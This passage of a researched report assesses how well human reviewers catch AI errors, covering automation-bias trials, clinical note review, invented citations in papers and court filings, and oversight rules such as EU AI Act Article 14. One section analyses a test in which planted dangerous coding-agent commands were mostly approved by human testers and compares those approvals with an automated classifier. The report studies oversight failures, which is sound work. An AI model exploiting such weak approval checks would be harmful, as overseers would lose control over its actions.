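The strongest positive result comes from Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), whose earlier trial with planted errors found that training did not fully protect physicians from bad advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, they gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a rating of each recommendation with a coloured light beside it. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

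According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the light's colour depended on how confident three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) were in the recommendation. The light was red if their average confidence fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but short of 100%, and green only at 100%. The recommendations came from ChatGPT-5.1, so only Claude and Gemini were rating another model's output.

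Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes research in which people relied less on wrong AI answers when the effort and benefits of engaging with explanations changed. A coloured warning light changes both, because it gives the reviewer less material to search and makes the search more likely to find an error. This might explain why it works when general effort doesn't.

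Suppose a reviewer has 500 minutes for 100 letters, three of which contain an error. Without a signal, each letter gets five minutes. If a signal flags ten letters, including two of the three faulty ones, the reviewer can spend two minutes on each unflagged letter and 32 on each flagged one, which is long enough to look up citations and read parts of the decisions. One flagged letter in five is faulty, compared with about one in 33 overall. By the formula for when to raise a query, if a needless query and a missed error are equally bad, the likelihood ratio required falls from about 32 to 4 for a flagged letter. A memo urging the reviewer to be careful would not change the time available, the error rate, or the evidence required.

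The third faulty letter, however, now gets two minutes of review instead of five. In the British breast-screening study, when the AI failed to mark a cancer, readers were far less likely to find it than when they worked without AI. Reviewers could likewise miss more errors in letters that have no flag. A firm that uses such signals therefore needs to measure separately what share of unflagged errors its reviewers catch.

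The trial also tested the two cues only together, so it doesn't show which one helped. The score combines results for sound and flawed recommendations, so it is not a detection rate. Half of the recommendations were flawed, far more than in ordinary use. The researchers also planted the errors, and models may recognise an inserted mistake more easily than an error they share. If all three raters had learned the same wrong fact, they would approve it and the reviewer would see a green light.

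### Checking a source

Recchia and colleagues found in their second study that looking things up can mislead reviewers, even though it seems the most reliable form of active review. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban. For each question, participants gave a first estimate, read an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

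The group with the list got 73% of the questions right and the group without it 74%. So after about sixteen hours of research each, participants were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer GPT-4 gave. The research also raised their confidence in GPT-4's answers, though by less when the answers were wrong. This happened even among participants who earned $15 for each correct answer.

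The likely reason is that a wrong answer usually contains many true claims. Suppose it makes six claims, one of them false. A person who checks two at random will find the false one a third of the time. Otherwise, both claims are true, and the person becomes more confident in a wrong answer. The lists from GPT-4 were meant to direct people to the claims that mattered, but experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to help.

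Another ten participants did the research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for firm conclusions, but the pattern fits the idea that seeing the answer first moves both good and bad researchers' scores towards the AI's own accuracy.

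These were hard questions for people without expertise, and the researchers had written or reworded them so that a direct search wouldn't find the answer. Looking up a citation is different, because a legal database can show whether the case exists, whatever the lawyer believes beforehand. Judging whether the case supports the argument is closer to what the freelancers had to do. People also defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify, according to the medical education review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. A rule that reviewers must "check the sources" is therefore likely to work well for invented cases and much less well for misread ones, unless it names the claim to check and the passage that would settle it.

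### Giving a reason or making an edit

Requiring reviewers to write down a reason for approving may not make them look for one in the text, because the AI has usually supplied one already. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. A coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour for four analytical choices and the final recommendation. The specialists didn't know this, and they went with the agent on 86% of the analytical choices.

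When the researchers then asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's talking points, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent at all. More than half considered the recommendation more their own work than the agent's. Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake. But a manager who read those justifications would have seen sensible, specific reasons and little sign that they came from the agent.

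Herdağdelen and colleagues asked for reasons after the work was finished, so they did not test whether people decide more carefully when they know in advance that they must give reasons. Telling them in advance may help. Requiring reviewers to quote the passage they relied on would make it harder to copy a reason from the AI than if a general reason were enough, at least if the AI hasn't already quoted that passage. Okoone recommends that reviewers record why they disagree with an AI system, but the experiment discussed in its post did not test this practice either.

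Compulsory edits have a more obvious weakness, since a reviewer can satisfy the rule by changing a comma. Some physicians in Biro's study edited flawed drafts without correcting the errors, even though no rule required them to edit. A rule might lead reviewers to read more closely, or it might lead them to make more cosmetic changes.

### Which kinds of activity have support

| What the reviewer does | What the experiments found | Support as a safeguard |
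|---|---|---|
| Judges before seeing the AI's answer | Cognitive forcing helped with meals, but judging first did not help with heart sounds | Mixed |
| Reads the AI's rationale | More agreement, no better decisions | None |
| Questions the AI | Accuracy stayed below that of the AI alone | Weak |
| Reads arguments for both answers | More of the AI's errors corrected, no clear gain overall | Tentative |
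| Follows a warning about a particular output | Higher diagnostic scores | Good, but from one trial |
| Researches a hard question | No gain over the AI alone, and more confidence in wrong answers | None for non-experts |
| Edits the output or gives a reason | No comparison with reviewers who didn't have to | Untested in these trials |

The table omits looking up a specific fact because none of these experiments tested it on its own. A workflow could combine this lookup with a warning signal by flagging a particular claim for the reviewer and opening the source that would confirm or refute it.

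Milligan recommends four kinds of active review in the Verdantix post. Choosing between alternative answers resembles the design with arguments for both sides, and checking the evidence works when the evidence is decisive. Software can easily enforce and log the other two, required edits and written reasons, which may make them attractive to vendors. A buyer could ask the vendor for detection rates with the feature on and off.

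## What field records and reported failures show

Some evidence about human review comes from ordinary work rather than experiments. A few research groups have compared clinical notes and the reference lists of scientific papers with reliable sources, and one AI company has published its users' approval rates alongside a test with planted commands. These records give some idea of how many errors reviewers faced, whereas court decisions and press reports about AI errors cover only those that got through and that someone later noticed.

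### Who corrected the dictated notes

O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) write in *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. This is one of the most encouraging results reported for human review. The numbers are right, but they come from a study in which two people corrected each note, and the doctor who signed it did much less of the work than the other person.

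*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined 217 notes that 144 doctors at two American health organisations dictated in 2016. Software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist edited the text, and the doctor then reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own accurate transcripts from the recordings and compared each version of the notes with them. They counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note, such as "Verapamil", a heart drug, in place of "Rapamune", which transplant patients take.

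| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 138 (63.6%) | 468 | 8,161 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 | 461 |
| Signed by the doctor | 17 (7.8%) | 21 | 328 |

The transcriptionists removed 91% of the clinically significant errors. The doctors removed about half of the 41 that remained, and 29% of the remaining errors of all kinds. These figures are net of any errors the edits introduced, so the doctors may have caught slightly more than half of the 41.

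Half is better than the one third that Biro's physicians managed with AI-drafted replies, and the doctors had the harder task because the transcriptionists could remove the obvious mistakes and leave them the subtle ones. The software got about seven words in every hundred wrong, often absurdly, as when it wrote "cereal" for "serial". But some doctors also missed obvious problems. When a transcriptionist couldn't make out a word, they left a row of question marks for the doctor to replace. Sixteen of the signed notes still contained these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant.

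Transcriptionists had to review the text actively, correcting it against a recording, while doctors could simply sign it. Doctors had the advantage of having seen the patient and dictated the note, but they typically signed about a day after the text came back, and in one case almost five months after.

Today's AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the note, usually send the draft straight to the clinician. O'Kane and colleagues quote the 63.6% and 7.8% when discussing clinicians' approval of such drafts, but don't mention the transcriptionists. A hospital that relied on those figures would credit its doctors with corrections that transcriptionists made. The doctors' own share of the correction is a better guide, though an imperfect one. Doctors working on unedited text would find more of the obvious errors, but AI scribes make fewer of those, and the errors they do make tend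 to read fluently. O'Kane and colleagues cite research that found hallucinations in about 1.5% of the sentences in AI-written notes. Of those hallucinations, 44% were serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them.

### An invented splint

A test in Seoul had a better result. Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, asked six emergency physicians to write discharge notes for 50 past cases. After an hour's break, they edited AI drafts for the same cases in a new order. One of the 50 drafts contained an invented statement that a splint and a dressing had been applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced one left it in.

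Five out of six is a detection rate of 83%, but it comes from a single error, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to almost 100%. The physicians took a median of 32 seconds per note with the draft and 69.5 seconds without it, so it is possible to catch an error and still save time.

These physicians had an advantage that most reviewers lack, because they had already written their own note on every case. But they were working from records of other people's patients, so the test doesn't show how well doctors would review notes about patients they had just treated, when they would know, for example, whether they had applied a splint. Zhou's doctors had been present at the events and still missed about half of the errors left for them.

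The test also gives no detection rate for omissions. Song and colleagues found six cases in which the draft had left something out. The same item was missing from 21 of the 36 corresponding notes that the physicians had written by hand, which the researchers took as a sign that it didn't matter much. But in the other 15, a physician had thought it worth including. The researchers did not report whether physicians restored the missing items, only whether they removed the invented splint.

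Editing did not raise the notes' average marks for accuracy either. Three other physicians, who did not know which version they were reading, marked the unedited drafts slightly higher for completeness and correctness than the edited notes. The differences disappeared when the researchers counted only the first 50 cases each physician marked, so this is weak evidence that editing made the notes worse. An average quality score can also miss what matters most about a review, because removing one invented treatment hardly changes the score.

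In live use, doctors don't simply approve whatever the AI writes. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In the hospital pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts, and nearly all drafts needed editing before they could be sent. This is somewhat reassuring, because an unused draft can't hurt anyone. But the researchers mostly measured how much the text changed, which doesn't show whether errors were corrected, and some of Biro's physicians edited flawed drafts without correcting the error.

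The reviewers who did well had something to compare the draft with. The transcriptionists had the recording, and the physicians in Seoul had their own earlier work on the case.

### Approving a coding agent's commands

AI coding agents write software and run commands on the user's computer. Many ask the user for permission before running a command, dozens or hundreds of times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's agent approve 97% of these prompts. It also reports that about 62% of users have at some point turned the prompts off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can change or delete files, and that a quarter of interactive sessions now start with the prompts off.

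A 97% approval rate is not evidence of carelessness, because most commands are routine. If 97% of commands are harmless and wanted, then 97% is the correct approval rate. The figure shows that reviewers rejected 3% of commands, but not what share of the bad commands they caught.

Anthropic also measured how often people catch a dangerous command. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for what they knew only as a coding study, and during each session replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

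Most of the 3% of commands that real users reject are probably harmless ones that the user didn't want. If users rejected only dangerous commands, and caught them at the testers' rate, 22% of all commands would have to be dangerous to produce a 3% rejection rate, which is hardly credible. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Users evidently give a plan more thought than a prompt to approve a command, but they may be rejecting plans they dislike rather than plans that contain errors.

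Testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits what Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue", although testers who got through 50 prompts may have differed from the others in ways such as how fast they worked. Fatigue can't fully explain the approvals, since testers let through about five in six of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

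Anthropic ran the same commands through an automated classifier, which blocks actions it classifies as risky. The published figures are detailed enough to compare the two checks command by command.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The classifier alone stopped 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.0%. Requiring the tester's approval as well would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. If the two checks had missed commands independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 that the classifier allowed, but they caught only six. The testers added so little partly because they missed most commands of every kind, and partly because they did even worse on those the classifier allowed.

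Anthropic used these results to justify a change to its own product, and the gaps in them favour that change. The company doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in this test, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but they worked in a test environment where deleting a file had no consequences for them, so they may have been less careful than people working on their own projects.

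The company's data from real use are inconclusive. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and the harm ratings came from another AI model.

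In August 2026, Anthropic made the classifier the default for individual and team subscribers who hadn't chosen another setting, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. It still advises people to review the agent's actions before high-stakes changes to live systems. A person who sees one such request a week may well review it more carefully than someone who sees a hundred a day, but the test included nobody who saw requests that rarely.

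### Invented references in peer review

Peer review is the best-documented case of experts letting hallucinations through. Before a journal or conference accepts a paper, several specialists read it and recommend whether to publish. A reference to a paper that doesn't exist is an unusually clear error, which anyone can catch with a search.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked for invented references in 2.5 million papers containing 111 million citations by searching for each cited title in large bibliographic databases. Some titles had always failed to match because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the researchers used the failure rate before ChatGPT as a baseline and attributed the later excess to AI. They estimate that almost 147,000 invented references appeared in papers in four large collections in 2025.

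To see how many invented references survive review, the researchers followed 2,241 biology preprints, papers that scientists post online before a journal has accepted them, through to publication. The published versions still contained 85.3% of the invented references, and authors, reviewers and editors had removed the rest. That removal rate probably understates what journals catch, because the sample excludes papers that were never published, including any in which a reviewer noticed an invented reference.

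The moderators of arXiv, a large preprint server, stopped somewhat more. Zhao and colleagues had access to 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected, and estimate that 78.8% of invented references get past the moderators. By August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were invented, 4.5 times the share in accepted ones. The moderators don't systematically check reference lists, and seem to have stopped most of these references only because they rejected the manuscripts for other flaws.

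Even crude fabrications can get past several expert reviewers. After NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, the AI-detection company GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the accepted papers and found 100 invented citations in 53 of them, including one that listed its author as "Firstname Lastname". *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) sorted the citations by type and classed two thirds as complete inventions. At least 29 carried a real link or identifier that led to an unrelated paper, so a reviewer who clicked would have seen a real publication and might have looked no further.

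Three to five specialists reviewed each paper, so these citations went undetected through between 159 and 265 expert readings. A search would have exposed most of them, and "Firstname Lastname" is recognisable as a placeholder without one. Ansari argues that if researchers who specialise in language models can't reliably detect such citations, the problem is systematic. But the evidence shows only that reviewers did not detect them, and it seems likelier that few read the reference lists at all.

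The NeurIPS figures also don't show what share of invented citations reviewers caught, because GPTZero scanned only accepted papers. Some reviewers may have spotted invented citations in the more than 16,000 submissions that the conference rejected.

In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) studied papers from three language-technology conferences and found that the share with at least one invented reference rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. These are minimum figures, because the researchers checked only references that pointed to certain sources and gave authors the benefit of the doubt. They describe reviewers who are short of time, face penalties for lateness, and often have to judge papers outside their field. Most of the affected papers had only one or two suspect references among about forty sound ones, and probably only a reader who knew the literature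 well would notice them.

Other fields show the same trend at lower levels. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), a study in *The Lancet* found an invented reference in one of every 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and one of every 277 in early 2026. Invented references in the proceedings of the main American conference on computing education rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026, though *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) describes them as still relatively rare.

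This rise and Queen and Zou's finding that newer models seldom invent citations can both be true. A paper that appears in early 2026 may contain references that an older model supplied a year before, and more authors now use AI.

Some conferences now run software over the reference lists. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of such tools, reports that the AI conference ICLR rejected papers with confirmed invented references in 2026 but also had many false alarms. Sakai and colleagues had many false alarms too. Their software flagged 2,950 papers, but when they checked these by hand, they found invented references in only 295. Among the 77 papers with four or more flagged references, 59 contained an invented one. A person still has to confirm each case, but has a specific title to look up.

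Zhao and colleagues say science is arguably the best case for catching hallucinations because it has searchable indexes and several layers of review. They expect more errors to survive in fields such as law and government. Courts do have one advantage, because a lawyer gains a great deal by finding an invented case in an opponent's filing, while a peer reviewer gains nothing by checking references.

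### Two thousand court decisions

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about hallucinated material. According to the legal data company Vaquill, it contained 2,184 decisions on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 at the end of 2025, so the number of decisions roughly tripled in under ten months.

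Charlotin includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated content, usually a fake citation. He also includes some in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed, and describes this as a judgement call. In one listed case from Missouri, the court refused to believe a lawyer who blamed typing errors and poor eyesight, but later accepted a technical audit suggesting that a human, not AI, had made the mistakes. An entry doesn't have to involve a punishment, and many courts only issued a warning.

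Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, as Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. These people had no partner or assistant to check their filings, so their cases don't show whether professional review works. In Vaquill's count of the American entries, 885 involved people without a lawyer and 587 involved lawyers. The number involving lawyers rose from four in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

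That growth could have several causes: more lawyers use AI, judges and opponents have learned to look for fake cases, and people now send Charlotin examples. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers drafted with AI over the same period, or how many contained an invented case that no one noticed, so the database gives neither an error rate nor a detection rate. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) has the same limitation, and its hundred British cases include suspected as well as confirmed ones.

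The chance that an error enters the database also depends on the opposing party. In a Connecticut case from November 2025, a lawyer cited three invented decisions against someone who had no lawyer. The judge noted that no adversary could point out the fakes, and the court had to investigate them itself. If it had been less thorough, the case would not have been counted. Judges can also introduce errors. In the same month, Colombia's Supreme Court quashed an order over false quotations that Charlotin attributes to a judge.

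### Sullivan & Cromwell's citation review

In April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, one of New York's leading law firms, acknowledged that AI hallucinations had caused errors in a court filing. Zhao and colleagues cite the *New York Times* report on the incident as one of several alarming examples. The case is more informative than most because the firm already had the safeguards people usually recommend after such an incident.

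The firm's lawyers had to complete training on the use of AI, and its rules required them to verify everything an AI tool produced. The document then went through a citation review, which should have caught whatever the author had missed. The reviewers didn't find the errors, and the opposing lawyers discovered them after the firm filed the document.

Someone breached policy by using AI output without verifying it, and the citation review then failed to catch the errors. Citation review exists for cases where the author hasn't checked, so it adds almost nothing if it works only when the author has. A firm that describes such an episode only as a breach of policy can overlook the failed review and conclude that its system is sound and that one person was at fault.

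The distinction affects what a firm should do next. It can respond to a breach with discipline, reminders or more training, although the trial of AI-trained physicians gives little reason to expect that training alone will be enough. After a failed review, the firm should examine the review itself. "Citation review" can mean confirming that each reference follows the court's format, or opening every decision and reading the passage the filing relies on. A reviewer who did the first job perfectly would still pass an invented case, so a firm can't tell from the errors alone whether its reviewers were careless or had the wrong instructions.

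The reviewers may also have assumed that the author had followed the rule and already looked up the cases. The opposing lawyers had a stronger reason to look, and they found the errors that the firm's reviewers had missed. But they were not part of the firm's safeguards, and the document was already before the court by then.

### Deloitte's refund

In 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government for a report that contained invented references. The employment department had paid about A$440,000 for the report, an independent assurance review of the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations.

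The department published the report in July. Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic who studies welfare law, then noticed that it cited sources that didn't exist, including a book falsely attributed to a colleague. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Rudge recognised the false book because he knew the supposed author's work. Sakai and colleagues think a reviewer needs this kind of expert familiarity.

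In October, the department replaced the report with a corrected version that left out the invented sources and disclosed that the consultants had used a language model, which the original had not mentioned. Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its fee, which Ansari puts at A$98,000. The department said the recommendations were unchanged.

Ansari attributes this and similar cases to inadequate verification. That must be broadly right, because adequate verification would have found a book that doesn't exist. But the refund doesn't show which check was inadequate. Someone at Deloitte may have read the reference list and found it plausible, or each person who handled the report may have assumed that another had checked it. The department also accepted and published the report, so its staff either didn't check the references or missed the same errors.

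Sullivan & Cromwell had a named review step, and it failed. In the Deloitte case, only the result is clear, so the case does not prove that a human reviewer overlooked the errors. The recommendations may have stayed the same because the underlying work was sound without the invented sources, or because the department was reluctant to reopen a report it had already accepted.

### What a reported failure leaves out

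One well-documented failure disproves the claim that a review step always catches hallucinations. It can also reveal how an error got through, as the Sullivan & Cromwell case does. But reported failures don't show how often review fails, because a lawyer who looks up a case, fails to find it and deletes the citation has no reason to tell anyone.

The 587 American entries that involve lawyers could have come from firms with either poor or excellent reviewers. Even if every faulty filing that left a law firm ended up in the database, there would be 587 entries whether reviewers inside the firms had caught half of 1,174 faulty drafts or 99% of 58,700.

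Charlotin's database has columns for the court, the type of hallucination, the AI tool and the penalty, but none for whether a second person had reviewed the filing. Even the tool is listed only as "Implied" or "Unidentified" in 466 of the 587 entries, by Vaquill's count. Courts can often decide whether the lawyer who signed a filing is responsible without asking who else read it.

The same gap affects firms that have never appeared in the database. A managing partner might conclude from a clean record that the firm's review works. The record could also mean that the firm's lawyers seldom use AI, that the models they use seldom invent cases, or that their opponents haven't checked their citations.

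## What laws, policies and audits accept as proof of oversight

A managing partner who takes a clean record as proof of good review will probably pass that conclusion on to the firm's board, its insurer or a regulator. They rarely read the letters or watch anyone review them, and rely instead on a description of the review. It therefore matters very much what they accept as proof that the review works.

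### How a click becomes an assurance

Suppose the partner who approved the letter with eleven citations spent four minutes on it and looked up none of the cited decisions. The table uses invented entries to show how that approval might be reported at each step up a reporting chain.

| Where the approval goes | What the record contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Approval log | The partner's name and the time | What the partner read, looked up or doubted |
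| Yearly summary | 1,000 letters, all reviewed, 0.4% rejected | How long each review took, and which reviewers rejected nothing |
| Risk register | "Human review: yes. Remaining risk: low" | The rejection rate, and the fact that nobody has measured the detection rate |
| Report to the board | "A qualified lawyer reviews all AI-drafted advice" | That the "low" rating was a guess |

The board can end up with a false belief even if nobody in this chain lies. The most damaging step is filling in the risk register, because whoever does it has to estimate how much risk remains after review, and that requires a detection rate. If 2% of letters contain an error and the risk manager assumes that reviewers catch 90% of those letters, the firm should expect two bad letters per thousand. If reviewers actually catch 20%, it should expect 16. When the register lists the risk only as "low", the board can't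 tell that the detection rate was assumed rather than measured.

The missing information was available from the start, because the partner knew that nobody had looked up the decisions. The register could also have read "human review: yes, detection rate not measured". That entry would not have exposed the invented decision, but it would have given the board a reason to ask questions.

### What an audit of the approvals can establish

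Auditors can test a control by questioning staff, watching them work, inspecting records or carrying out the control again themselves. Inspecting records takes the least effort for an approval step. An auditor might pick 25 letters, confirm that each has a name and a time recorded against it, and find no exceptions. A letter with an invented decision would also pass, because this test checks only that an approval was recorded.

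An audit can give a vague control a perfect result, because the auditor tests the control as the firm described it. The firm wrote "a partner approves every letter", and a partner had approved every letter, so the auditor was right to pass it. If the firm had written "a partner confirms that every cited decision exists", the auditor would have had to look for evidence of those confirmations.

Repeating the review is a better test, but audit samples are often too small to catch rare errors. In the earlier example of the firm with the better model, a random sample of 25 approved letters would have about a two-in-three chance of containing no faulty ones. An auditor could instead plant errors and check whether reviewers catch them.

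### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known legal requirement for human oversight. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use.

High-risk systems under the AI Act are either stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, or parts of products already subject to EU safety law. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites the Commission's estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. A law firm's tool for drafting letters to clients doesn't obviously fit either group, so Article 14 probably wouldn't cover the partner's approval. The article would cover an employer's system for summarising and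 ranking job applications, which could invent a gap in a candidate's career or leave out a qualification.

Article 14 does not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). Article 14 will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to those in regulated products from 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). A company that claims in 2026 that its oversight complies with Article 14 is therefore describing its preparations for a future duty.

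The provider, meaning the company that supplies the system, must enable overseers to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output
- stop the system.

Article 14 concerns what overseers must be able to do, including detect anomalies, but it sets no detection rate and doesn't expressly require anyone to measure one. An employer could point to a manual, a training course, a "reject" button and a "stop" button even if its recruiters approved every summary without reading it.

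Laux and Ruschemeier favour a stricter reading, arguing that a requirement for effective oversight is meaningless if nobody assesses whether the measures work. Their argument is reasonable, and a court might accept it. But Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, had concluded that reading a duty to test oversight empirically into the Commission's original proposal, which also used the word "effectively", would go too far. Technical standards under the Act could settle the matter by defining what counts as effective.

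Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14, which mentions automation bias, is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. Automation bias is also the only psychological bias named in the Act. However, overseers need only be able to "remain aware" of it, and Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat this as a duty to print a warning. A warning may not achieve much, since Skitka's students knew that their computer aid made mistakes and still followed them.

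The explicit duty also falls on the provider, which has less influence than the employer over some of the causes. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the employer decides how many applications a recruiter must review each day. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this duty should include measures against automation bias, although Article 26 doesn't mention it.

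Enforcement would be difficult too, because one wrong approval rarely proves that the reviewer deferred to the machine. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that expert witnesses could examine the review conditions, including the logged times. Three seconds spent on a two-page summary would be strong evidence that nobody read it, but ten minutes would show only that the page was open. They also point out that overseers must protect fundamental rights, and people may disagree about whether a ranking was fair. Invented facts are easier to judge, because a candidate either has a claimed qualification or doesn't. Regulators could therefore ask for measured detection rates for hallucinations, even where they can't for unfairness.

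Article 14 has one stronger rule, which covers remote biometric identification systems. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Laux objects that two people are too few to gain much from pooling their judgements, and would add a third if the aim is better judgement. That objection applies to groups that vote, but here both people must confirm a match, so one attentive person is enough to stop a false one. The greater danger is that both will miss the same errors.

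### Data protection law and voluntary frameworks

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Adding a human reviewer can take a decision outside this rule, so an organisation has a legal reason to employ one even if the reviewer does nothing useful.

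Regulators have tried to rule out token review. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) quotes a working party of European data protection authorities as saying that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The UK Information Commissioner's Office likewise said that rubber-stamping a decision does not take it outside Article 22. Both expect reviewers to have the authority to change the decision and to weigh the system's advice against all other relevant information. This requires more than the right to reject the system's advice, because it concerns what the reviewer considers.

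According to Green, both bodies warn that decisions should count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the system too often. But this test is weaker than the principle behind it, because a perfect reviewer of a very reliable system would also agree almost every time. The rejection rate in an approval log has the same flaw.

In the United States, following a voluntary framework can also serve as proof. The AI Risk Management Framework, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives organisations a systematic way to manage AI risks. Htin writes in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that a Texas law protects developers from liability if they comply with this framework or another nationally recognised one. Htin wants courts to go further and presume a developer negligent unless it can document that it followed the framework.

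This is in tension with Htin's own criticism that oversight laws require a human presence without ensuring that the person can oversee the system. A file of documents could have the same weakness. It may show that a company took care in assigning a reviewer and writing a procedure, but unless the company has measured whether the reviewer catches errors, the file is not evidence that they do. Safe harbours do let companies find out in advance what a court will expect. A safe harbour that required a detection test would keep that benefit and make the documents more informative.

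### Green's review of 41 policies

Green collected 41 documents from around the world on human oversight of government algorithms. Of these, 23 are laws or bills, eight are official guidance, and ten are about risk assessments in American criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. These proportions may not hold for oversight policies overall, because Green found the documents through searches, academic literature and news reports, and included the risk assessments because they were controversial.

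The documents rarely cited evidence that people could do what the policies expected of them. When they did cite research, they usually warned about the limits of human oversight, especially people's tendency to rely too much on an algorithm's advice. None required an agency to test how well people and an algorithm worked together before using the algorithm.

Green then compared the policies with research on human behaviour and concluded that people can't reliably perform any of the oversight functions. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. When American judges departed from the advice of risk assessments, they often did so to detain people the algorithm had recommended for release, so using discretion didn't mean they were correcting errors.

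Green acknowledges contrary evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an evaluation found that staff had overridden many of a child-welfare tool's errors. Most of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which a reviewer can't look up. A reviewer can expose some hallucinations, such as an invented court decision, with a simple search, so the conclusion that people can't reliably oversee algorithms is too broad for those cases. It applies better when the reviewer has to judge whether a long summary fairly represents the file it is based on.

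Green's second criticism is that oversight policies make flawed systems seem acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they also used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular. If the score can't change a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it can, the court's worries about its accuracy still apply.

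The same reasoning applies to a company that considers its AI drafts too unreliable to send without review. Its decision to send reviewed drafts is justified only to the extent that it has evidence the review works.

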